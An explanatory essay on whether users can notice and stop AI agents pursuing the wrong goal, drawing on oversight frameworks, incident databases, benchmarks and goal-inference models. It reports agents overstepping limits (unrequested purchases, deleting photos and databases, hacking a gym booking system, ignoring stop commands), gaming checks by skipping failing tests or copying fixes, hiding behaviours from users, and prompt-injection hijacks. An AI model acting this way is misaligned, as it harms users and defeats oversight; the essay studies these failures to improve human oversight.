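# Whether users can notice and correct an AI agent that is pursuing the wrong goal

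## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with limited direct supervision. A chatbot answers questions, but an agent might search websites, fill in forms, write to people and spend money while its user checks on it only occasionally. Sometimes the agent pursues a goal the user didn't want. Companies that sell agents, and many proposals for governing them, rely at least partly on the user to notice this and step in.

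*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, illustrates the problem with an invented case. A user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He meant this as a request for research, but in under ten minutes Operator had bought the eggs and paid for delivery, for $31 in all, according to the article as listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was looking into why the agent occasionally doesn't ask for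 confirmation.

### Who is involved, and what can go wrong

The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the product around it, including the interface and the agent's tools. The user sets the task. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI trains the model behind a scheduling assistant, another company writes the app and the template for invitations, and a customer specifies a meeting. Roles can overlap. OpenAI also runs part of the infrastructure in this example, so it is a deployer too. Any of these parties could have prevented the plane ticket purchase, but only the user knew for certain that the task was about a cake, which is a large part of why the user looks like a natural safeguard.

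A goal error occurs when the agent works towards something other than what the user wanted, however well it carries out each step. The plane ticket was a goal error, even though the agent presumably made no mistakes in finding a flight, filling in the passenger's details and paying. An execution error is a badly done step towards the right goal, as when an agent buying cream cheese orders ten tubs because it misread the pack size.

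The distinction has a precedent in research on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described agents that kept their skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursued the wrong goal. Such an agent might avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place. They thought this might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Goal errors may also be harder for users to notice, because a botched step often results in a failed payment or an error message, while a task with the wrong goal may finish without errors and produce a receipt.

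It is not always clear whether an agent has pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a coding agent in a biology laboratory that was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within tolerance and passed. The agent did one step badly and got lucky if the scientists wanted only a number, but it delivered the wrong thing if they wanted a measurement of the group.

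An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without intending to overstep. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, with scores for each on overreach and deception. In these cases the agent knowingly exceeded its scope or hid what it did. An agent that honestly mistook "Japanese cheesecake" for a reason to fly to Japan would not belong on the list, but the user would lose just as much money.

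A few more terms describe what the user can see and do. A trace is the full record of a run. It consists of the agent's reasoning text (which researchers call a chain of thought), its tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a flight search or a payment page) and the results of those calls. The trace of the cheesecake run would contain the search for flights, and perhaps a sentence on why the agent thought of Japan. An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse a particular action, such as paying for that ticket. Interruptibility means that a user can stop an agent at any time without the stop causing new harm. An agent lacks it if stopping it after it has sent two of five meeting invitations leaves two people expecting a meeting that nobody is arranging.

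### The claim about legibility

Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: testing whether the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for consequential ones, giving it sensible default behaviour, making its activity easy for the user to understand, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and ensuring that it can be interrupted.

Legibility is how easily an observer can tell, from what the product displays, which goal the agent is pursuing. The more a user knows about an agent's actions and internal reasoning, the easier it can be to notice that something has gone wrong and to intervene, during the run or afterwards. Shavit and colleagues say that revealing the agent's reasoning lets users spot errors, "including identifying when a system is pursuing the wrong goal". They suggest that deployers might expose everything, including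 tool results. At a minimum, deployers should perhaps provide a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than approval prompts do.

It is plausible that users who can see an agent's reasoning could spot a wrong goal, but Shavit and colleagues cite no experiment in which users did. They also raise several doubts themselves. Access to the reasoning makes noticing possible, but we would still need to measure how often users notice.

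An agent's reasoning text may be unfaithful. Early work showed that models sometimes do not rely on their chains of thought when they reason, so a sensible-looking argument may give the user a false sense of security. Asking the agent afterwards why it acted does not solve this, since the answer is likely to be a confabulation. Shavit (2024), in the talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, called the evidence on this mixed.

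Traces may also become too long to read. In 2023 agents were already producing thousands of words per action, and Shavit and colleagues expected the volume to outgrow what a user could follow. Shavit said in his talk that users will therefore need summaries, and asked what a summary might hide. Passi and Singh describe a team of five cooperating agents that was asked which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log came to 7,230 words.

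Approval has a different weakness. Someone who must approve many actions has to decide quickly and so thinks less about each one, whether or not the prompt gives enough context to show what the action implies. Shavit and colleagues feared that approvals would become a "rubber stamp". They left open how to prevent that and how a user could pick out the most likely mistakes among many actions. They added that the seven practices alone would not fully mitigate the risks of even 2023's AI systems.

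When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured customers that "you're always in control", on the grounds that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh, who quote the line, object that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because long stretches of good work make people complacent. If they are right, more reliable agents will make fewer goal errors, but users will be no better at catching the ones that remain.

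### Six conditions that must all hold

For a user to stop a goal error, six things have to be true in the same run.

1. A sign of the error exists. Something in the plan, the reasoning, the actions or the output differs from what a correct run would contain. With the fruit flies, the final numbers held no such sign, and the scientists found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.
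2. The product displays the sign. A purchase that goes through without a confirmation request gives the user nothing to refuse.
3. The user looks. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, cites an eye-tracking study of people visiting secure websites, most of whom never even tried to find the lock icon in the browser.
4. The user understands what the sign means. A flight search halfway down a trace is easy to misread for someone who assumes that the agent is checking the price of imported flour.
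5. The user acts in time. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* relays the account of a man who says that Meta's agent Muse arranged a pickup for a keyboard he was selling, and that he learned of it only after the buyer had arrived at his building. The evidence is his own post and screenshots.
6. The action takes effect. A researcher at Meta gave an agent access to her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, she sent repeated stop commands from her phone, and the agent carried on until she terminated the process by hand.

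Researchers on human oversight have drawn up similar lists. Cranor's list is about security warnings, which users must notice, attend to for long enough, understand and know how to respond to. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Intentions matter because someone may be able to check an agent but not care to make the effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which responds in part to the EU's legal requirement that people oversee high-risk AI systems, has the list closest to the six conditions above. Its conditions are that the information is available, that the overseer detects it, interprets it correctly and is able to act, and that a workable intervention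 exists.

Because all six conditions must hold, losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition holds in 80% of the runs in which the agent has the wrong goal, and that the conditions are independent, so that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six hold is then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

The user stops about a quarter of the goal errors, although no single stage looks especially bad. Perfecting one stage raises the total only to 33%. To stop 80% of the errors, each stage would have to succeed about 96% of the time. One very weak stage also limits the total. If users look at the screen in only one run out of five, a clearer explanation there cannot raise the total above 20%.

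Independence is the doubtful part. A tired user probably looks less and also understands less, and when failures cluster in the same runs, the total rises above 26%. It could reach 80% if all the failures coincided. If they fell in different runs, it could drop to zero. The calculation can do without the assumption if each figure is conditional on the stages before it:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{sign}) \times P(\text{displayed} \mid \text{sign}) \times P(\text{looks} \mid \text{displayed}) \times \dots$$

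That formula is exact, but using it requires measuring every stage for the same AI product and the same kind of error.

The chain is an accounting aid, not a finding, and the 26% doesn't describe any actual product. Cranor likewise offered her framework as something like a checklist, and warned that people may skip or repeat steps in practice. Repetition can help, since two independent chances at 26% give a 46% chance of at least one success, though the second chance may come after the agent has paid for the ticket. The chain also leaves out false alarms. A user who halted every run at the first step would let no goal error through but would get no work done.

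### Why evidence on other errors is only indirect

Experiments on people who supervise agents often study problems other than goal errors, such as dangerous commands, bugs in code, or web pages that manipulate the agent. How far the results apply to goal errors depends on which stage of the chain each experiment measures.

A reviewer can recognize that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous without knowing what the user wanted. Buying a plane ticket is ordinary, and is wrong only if the user asked for something else, such as baking supplies. A person with no technical training may approve a destructive command written in unfamiliar syntax, but would still notice at once that the agent had bought a ticket to Japan instead of flour. Cranor makes the related point about security that people are sometimes better judges than software when the judgement depends on context that is hard to write down.

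Bugs are mostly execution errors, and tests can often expose them. But an agent that builds the wrong feature flawlessly may pass every test it wrote for that feature. Manipulative web pages are more relevant to the question, because their hidden instructions can make an agent work for an attacker, which is a goal error. However, the evidence of that error is in text the attacker has reason to disguise. Whether users notice such text is therefore weak evidence of whether they would notice that an agent had misread their request without being manipulated.

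Findings about attention and control probably transfer best because they depend little on the kind of error. People who have stopped reading approval prompts will miss any kind of error the prompts would have shown them, and a stop button that does nothing is useless whatever the error. Findings about understanding transfer much less well. Studies of how people verify an agent's work come closer to the question, such as the three that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) ran on how useful action traces are for checking a computer-use agent. But participants whose job is to check the agent's work will do it far more reliably than people who delegated their shopping so they could think about something else.

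## How an agent comes to pursue the wrong goal, and what the user sees of it

Goal errors have several causes, and the cause affects how easily a user can catch the error. If an agent breaks a written instruction, the user can check its actions against the text, but if it violates a preference the user never stated, they can only check its actions against their own idea of what they wanted.

Many of the cases below come from Reddit. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts for failures of delegated work and sorted the failures into 23 categories. They then used a language model to turn the posts into short survey scenarios, each showing one category. The scenarios stay close to what users reported, but none is a record of a single event.

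### Six causes of goal errors

An agent may misread an instruction, as when the agent Operator took a request to find cheap eggs as a request to buy them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

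Misreading an instruction can be hard to distinguish from an execution error. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports a manual review of 100 failed runs in which the most common fault (21.9%) was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Guessing a figure that the agent could have looked up in a spreadsheet is an execution error, whereas guessing that "clean up" means "delete" is a goal error, because the agent can't look up what the user meant in the spreadsheet.

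Users also leave many of their expectations unstated. In one of the Reddit scenarios, a programmer asks for a couple of small code changes, expecting to review them before they are uploaded. The agent makes the changes and immediately uploads them to the project's online copy, overwriting a branch that the programmer has been keeping clean. The programmer never forbade this, and no approval prompt appears. An onlooker might see nothing wrong, since programmers upload code all the time.

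Sometimes the agent does what the user asked and then keeps going. It can also break a limit the user has set. Suppose a user tells an agent to work only in the folder for a payments service, then sees in the command log that it has moved up a level and edited a file in a different project. The user interrupts and repeats the rule, but a few minutes later the agent does it again. The violation is easy to recognise because the user stated a boundary and was watching the log.

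*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured this kind of overreach in four coding agent products. It put them through 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all, and counted the runs in which the agent did something out of scope, such as deleting unrelated files. Removing text that spelled out what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of such runs by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model the products shared. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

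People rarely list everything that is off limits when they hand over a chore, so the version without the text is probably closer to ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both benchmarks favour tasks that bring out this behaviour, so neither rate is an estimate for everyday work. On one *SNARE* task, all four agents leaked the passwords of a live system while moving a database to a new format. A user who checked only whether the move had worked would not have noticed the leak.

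An agent may also depart from a plan that the user has accepted. In one scenario, a user wants an app to stop creating two kinds of notification. The agent's plan includes a small tool for deleting old notifications, which the agent describes in its recap as available to run later. A few minutes later, the user opens the admin console and finds the whole database empty. The logs show that the agent ran a command that wipes everything. An accepted plan gives the user a clear standard for judging what the agent does, but this user would have had to follow the log live to benefit from it.

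Agents sometimes satisfy a measure of success instead of the purpose behind it, which Mittal and colleagues call deceptive optimisation. One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. In a related scenario, an agent asked to diagnose a bug searches the project's history, finds the fix a human later wrote, and copies it almost word for word. The benchmark marks the bug as solved, so the user gets a false sign of success, which may well be worse than no sign. The trace would show the search, but someone looking at a passing result has little reason to open the trace.

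Someone other than the user can also redirect an agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. Wang and colleagues describe two similar incidents, though neither account mentions text hidden in a web page. In one, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and entered deceptive prompts, and nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. In the other, an agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded like routine administration, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. However an agent is hijacked, its user didn't write the instruction that explains its behaviour and may never see it.

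### The right goal by unwanted means

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, had asked a personal agent to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for such assistants.

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* gives the fullest sequence of events. Within minutes, the agent reported that it had found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It later replied that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes the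 agent's message: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The cancellation had gone through, and Andrew was now third.

Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it had no way to put the other person back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it apologised and promised not to touch anyone else's spot. Andrew then had it draft an email to the software company about the flaw. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* says the agent also booked him into a class months ahead, whereas Tom's Hardware says it only offered to.

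The agent moved Andrew up the list, as he wanted. Whether it still made a goal error depends on whether what he wanted included not pushing a stranger out of the queue. If it did, the agent competently did something he did not want. Including this seems better for thinking about oversight, since Andrew would presumably have refused this step if the agent had asked him. As The Indian Express pointed out in a later article, he had not authorised it to get him a place by any means necessary. He had also only asked whether moving up was possible, so the agent treated a question as an instruction, much as Operator did with the eggs.

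The agent told Andrew plainly what had happened, so he did not have to search a trace to find out, but it told him only after the cancellation. The one earlier sign was its message about booking beyond the gym's limit, which showed that it would look for ways around the rules. Someone who wanted a place in the class might have taken that message as good news.

### How readily agents press on

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents for blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark has 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns of this bias.

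- In some tasks the instruction is harmless but the context is not. The agent has to post the contents of a text file as a comment, for example, and the file contains a death threat.
- Others are ambiguous. The user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and agents that went by the file names often ran one that deleted everything.
- The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

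A separate language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent showed a blindly goal-directed intention and whether it fully carried that intention out. Its judgments matched human annotators' 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. Across nine models, the agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 the highest (95.5%), with GPT-5 at 85.5%. On the ambiguous tasks, which most resemble the everyday goal errors above, the averages were 74.0% for intention and 42.6% for completion.

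Two small models had high rates of intention but completed few of the harmful actions, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to a lack of skill. Asking the agent to pause and reflect before each step helped most models. Claude Opus 4's rate of intention fell from 63.3% to 21.1%.

Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably brought out the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents go wrong on ordinary tasks. Some of the tasks also don't involve a wrong goal. For example, an agent that tries to set aside 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk is doing what the user asked, even though the attempt is pointless.

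In some of these runs, an attentive user could have noticed the problem before the agent acted. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the file permissions it had been asked to set were insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. In other runs, the reasoning text was about where to click and which keyboard shortcut to use, and a user reading it would have learned nothing about whether the agent should be doing the task.

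The models in that study are old, and there seem to be no published results for newer ones on the same tasks. The nearest evidence is a small pilot in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code 80 times on tasks with obstacles such as a missing web page. In 53 of the runs, the agent showed at least one behaviour that the researchers classed as medium or high severity, and it did not disclose 32% of these behaviours to the user. Turning on a mode that makes Claude Code persist towards a goal raised the number of these behaviours from 39 to 52. The pilot's tasks and measure are too different to compare its results with the 80.8%, so it remains unclear whether newer models are less prone to blind goal-directedness. But the pilot suggests that a much more capable model can still behave badly when it meets an obstacle.

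### What users report, and what they think they would notice

The Reddit posts in the study by Mittal and colleagues date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight communities, several devoted to coding. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 failures in total. Compared with human annotations of 95 posts, its labels were nearly always right (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures (recall 0.66).

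Five of the 23 categories relate most directly to goal errors. Mittal and colleagues don't use that term, so the last column is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Category | What the agent does | Share of failure instances | Goal error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit requirement about how to do the work | 13.0% | Sometimes |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected procedure or accepted plan | 11.5% | Sometimes |
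| Scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% | Yes |
| Deceptive optimisation | Achieves apparent success without the underlying aim | 1.9% | Yes |
| Planning failure | Makes a plan that diverges from the task or from reasonable expectations | 1.8% | Mostly |

The two largest categories include both cases where the agent pursues the wrong goal and cases where it doesn't. An agent that ignores the instruction "run tests first" may still be working towards the right goal. But in one scenario, the user tells the agent to fix exactly two errors and leave everything else alone, and it rewrites large parts of the project. Similarly, an execution deviation can be a skipped review step or a wiped database. Planning failures include plans that reframe the goal and plans that are merely too complicated.

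The bottom three rows add up to 11.2% of the reported failures, and all five add up to 35.7%. The share of goal errors is probably between these two figures, although other categories, such as taking consequential actions without asking (4.2%), may also contain a few.

These shares do not measure how common the failures are. People tend to post about what is frustrating or unusual, and more than half of the posts came from two communities. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases in which the model wasn't good enough at the task, so many execution errors are missing from the total. The ranking of the categories on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants in their own survey had experienced each one (Spearman's ρ = 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

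The survey involved 73 heavy users of agents, 45% of them in software engineering. Mittal and colleagues first asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants were later shown scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Asking people to recall failures will therefore miss many that they have experienced.

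Each participant rated five categories of failure on five-point scales for severity and ease of noticing, so each category had only 14 to 17 raters. Participants tended to rate the more severe categories as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Bypassing a security control, acting without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done were all rated as severe and hard to notice.

A safeguard that relies on users is weaker if the most serious failures are also the hardest to notice. The survey is limited evidence of this, because it measured how noticeable respondents thought failures were and did not ask them to find any in a running agent. Only 187 of the 365 ratings came from people who had experienced the failure they were rating, and the rest came from people who had to imagine it. People who had not experienced a failure but found it plausible rated it as more serious and harder to notice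 than people who had. Part of the correlation could therefore arise because rare failures had more raters who were guessing.

The experienced raters can only report failures they noticed at some point, so their ratings leave out any they never noticed. This probably makes the failures look easier to catch than they are.

### How the product's set-up shapes what the user sees

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied incidents rather than users' opinions. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched for agent products, tags and titles to find 950 candidates, then checked the source reports and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed in its interaction with people.

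Two of the researchers developed the list of failure modes from a random 200 of these incidents, revising it over more than sixteen rounds. They then classified the full set, and an incident could fall under several modes. They also recorded how autonomously the system was acting. Low autonomy means that the user takes part in each of the system's contributions, and high autonomy means that the system works on its own between points where the user is involved.

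| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
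| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violation, the largest mode, is also the closest to a goal error. In these incidents, which include the egg purchase, the agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. The counts cover publicly documented incidents, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures occur in use. Only 242 of the 695 incidents involved high autonomy. Many of the others involved chatbots, such as a companion app that kept making sexual advances, and have little to do with users overseeing a long task.

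All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model. They point to how much the agent does without involving the user, whether the user is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, it might still have misread the request, but it would have returned a list of eggs and the user would have lost nothing. The misreading of the family photographs request would have come to light in time if the agent had given the user a list of files to check before removing any.

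This is convincing for individual cases, but the incidents don't test it. To test it, researchers would have to run the same model on the same task under different set-ups and compare what the user could notice and prevent. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating products this way but have not done so. They also put users who approve a plan beforehand in the same high-autonomy group as users who see only a summary at the end, although the two differ greatly in what they could still stop. Because most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, some of the differences between the two columns may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists cover.

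## Inferring a goal from actions

A user who watches an agent work mostly sees actions, such as a search, a new page or a completed form. To notice a goal error, the user has to infer the agent's goal from these actions. People routinely do this with each other, as when someone sees a neighbour carry a suitcase to a taxi and assumes the neighbour is going on a trip. Psychologists have modelled this kind of inference mathematically, and roboticists have used their models to design movements that reveal what a robot is reaching for. One can use the same mathematics to estimate how early a user could catch a goal error, and to find cases in which watching the agent's actions cannot help.

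### Planning in reverse

According to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, observers assume that an agent plans more or less rationally, and they run that planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that reach it cheaply. An observer starts with the actions and asks which goal would have made them sensible. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in a goal $g$ after seeing actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ is

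$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g) \times P(a_1 \mid g) \times \dots \times P(a_t \mid g)$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave goal $g$ before the run. Each other term is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would take a given action in the situation it was in. The probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1, so one goal can become more likely only if others become less likely.

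To fill in these probabilities, the observer needs some idea of how agents choose. The usual assumption is that better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(a)$ is the value of the action for reaching the goal, defined as the negative of its expected cost, and the sum covers every action available at that point. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If $\beta$ is 2, an action whose expected cost is one unit lower than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent acts at random, so its actions give no information about its goal.

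To test this account, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their average ratings correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.98) with the predictions of the best model, in which the dot occasionally changes its goal.

The results for individual mazes are more informative than the correlation. When the shortest routes to two goals followed the same path around a wall, participants rated those goals about equally until the routes separated. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to one of the goals. If the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought that goal less likely, even though the dot had made the same moves as in the maze without a gap. They could infer this only because they saw the whole maze and knew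 that the sensible route to that goal went through the gap.

A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, did nearly as well (r = 0.97). It went wrong when the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. This is a problem for users who look at an agent only occasionally, because they may see an ambiguous step without the history that would explain it.

Later work supports the general account for simple physical tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw one action on a set of blocks and chose which of two final arrangements the agent intended. In a related task, they inferred the action from the result. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at r = 0.88.

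### How long the user has to act

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent sets out to buy a finished cheesecake instead. Before the run, the user thinks there is a 5% chance of this misunderstanding. The agent then takes four actions. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity there are only two possible goals.

| Action | How many times likelier under the wrong goal | User's belief in the wrong goal |
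|---|---|---|
| Before the run | | 5% |
| Opens a search engine | 1 | 5% |
| Searches for "Japanese cheesecake" | 1 | 5% |
| Opens the website of a Japanese bakery | 10 | 34% |
| Pays for an order at the bakery | 10 | 84% |

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 5% belief is odds of 1 to 19. An agent looking for a recipe would also open a search engine and type in the name of the cake, so these actions leave the odds unchanged. Opening the bakery's website multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 19, or about 34%. Paying multiplies them by ten again, giving 100 to 19, or about 84%. The user still can't be certain, because this bakery also sells flour and cake tins.

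If the bakery doesn't give refunds, the user had one chance to step in, after the agent opened the website and before it paid. The intervention window is the period between the first visible sign of a goal error and the first action that nobody can undo. If the first sign comes at step $s$ and the first irreversible action at step $k$, the user has $k - s$ chances to step in. Here that is $4 - 3 = 1$. If the first sign is the irreversible action, the user has no chance to step in.

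Even the one chance is less useful than it looks, because a belief of 34% means that the agent is probably doing the right thing. A user who stops the agent only when an error seems more likely than not will wait, and the payment will go through. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on the stakes. If the wrong purchase would cost $L$, a needless interruption would cost $C$, and stopping would avert the whole loss, the user should stop the agent when

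$$p \times L > (1-p) \times C$$

where $p$ is the belief in the wrong goal. At 34%, stopping is worthwhile if the loss is more than 1.9 times the cost of the interruption. At the initial 5%, it would have to be more than 19 times as large. So it makes sense to interrupt an agent on fairly weak evidence before an expensive purchase, but not before every web search.

The user's conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. If the agent misunderstands such requests only once in 200 runs, the same four actions raise a careful user's estimate of the chance that it has misunderstood to about 5% after the website and 33% after the payment. Even a user without the complacency that Passi and Singh describe should need stronger evidence to suspect a reliable agent, so they will tend to step in later when it does go wrong.

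An approval prompt can help because it shows an action before the agent takes it. If the product asks for permission to pay the bakery, the user can reach 84% before the money leaves the account, but only if they read the prompt and think about what it implies.

### Why efficient behaviour can be hard to read

People who work beside a robot need to know what it is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable from legible movement, which are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

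On the assumption that people expect efficient movement, predictability falls exponentially with the cost $C$ of the path $\xi$:

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C(\xi)}$$

Legibility is the observer's average belief in the robot's actual goal $g^*$ over the course of the movement, with more weight on the early part. For an agent that acts in $T$ separate steps, this becomes

$$\text{legibility} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, P(g^* \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

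where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for earlier steps. In the cheesecake run, the agent's actual goal was to buy a finished cake. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the legibility of the run is only about 19%, because most of the evidence comes at the end.

An agent's most efficient path often makes its goal harder to infer than a less direct path would. For example, if a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, the straight path takes the least effort. But most of that path would also be a good way to reach the left-hand cup, so an observer can't tell which cup the robot is reaching for. Swinging out to the right first wastes a little effort, but it would waste much more if the robot were reaching for the left-hand cup, so the observer can rule that cup out early.

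Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their models, including the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then tested how far a robot can exaggerate its movements. Novice users found exaggerated movement significantly more legible, up to a certain level of surprise. Beyond that level, the movement confused them, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot intended. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reported that predictable and legible motion also helped a person and a robot work together better and more fluently on a physical task.

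A software agent could do something similar. If it is only meant to find the cheapest eggs, it might enter each price in a comparison table as it goes, which would be wasted effort if it were about to buy them. Legibility can help even if the agent doesn't realise it has misread the request. An agent that wrongly thinks it should buy the eggs might ask about a delivery time early on, which would alert the user well before it pays. Legibility helps less if the agent has a reason to hide its goal. Dragan showed that the mathematics of legibility also applies to deception, since an agent that can work out which actions would reveal its goal can avoid them.

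Researchers have extended the idea from movement to sequences of decisions. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies it to teams by rewarding agents for actions that reveal their objective. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated legible plans for standard planning problems, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a desired one. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and how much legibility could be improved varied with the type of problem. They note that some problems may have no sufficiently legible plan. Their method scores plans with a mathematical model of an observer, so the benefit to human observers has yet to be measured.

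### What changes with software agents

Whether an agent is a robot arm or a shopping assistant, its efficient actions can look the same under different goals, and the observer has to act before the agent causes damage. But the people watching the dots had a much easier task than a user does.

They chose among three goals marked on the screen, whereas a request can be misread in many ways. A user can't weigh an action against a goal that hasn't occurred to them. But the user has the advantage of knowing what the goal should be, so they need only notice that the actions fit it badly. Even then, actions that seem to fit badly may be a clever route to the right goal.

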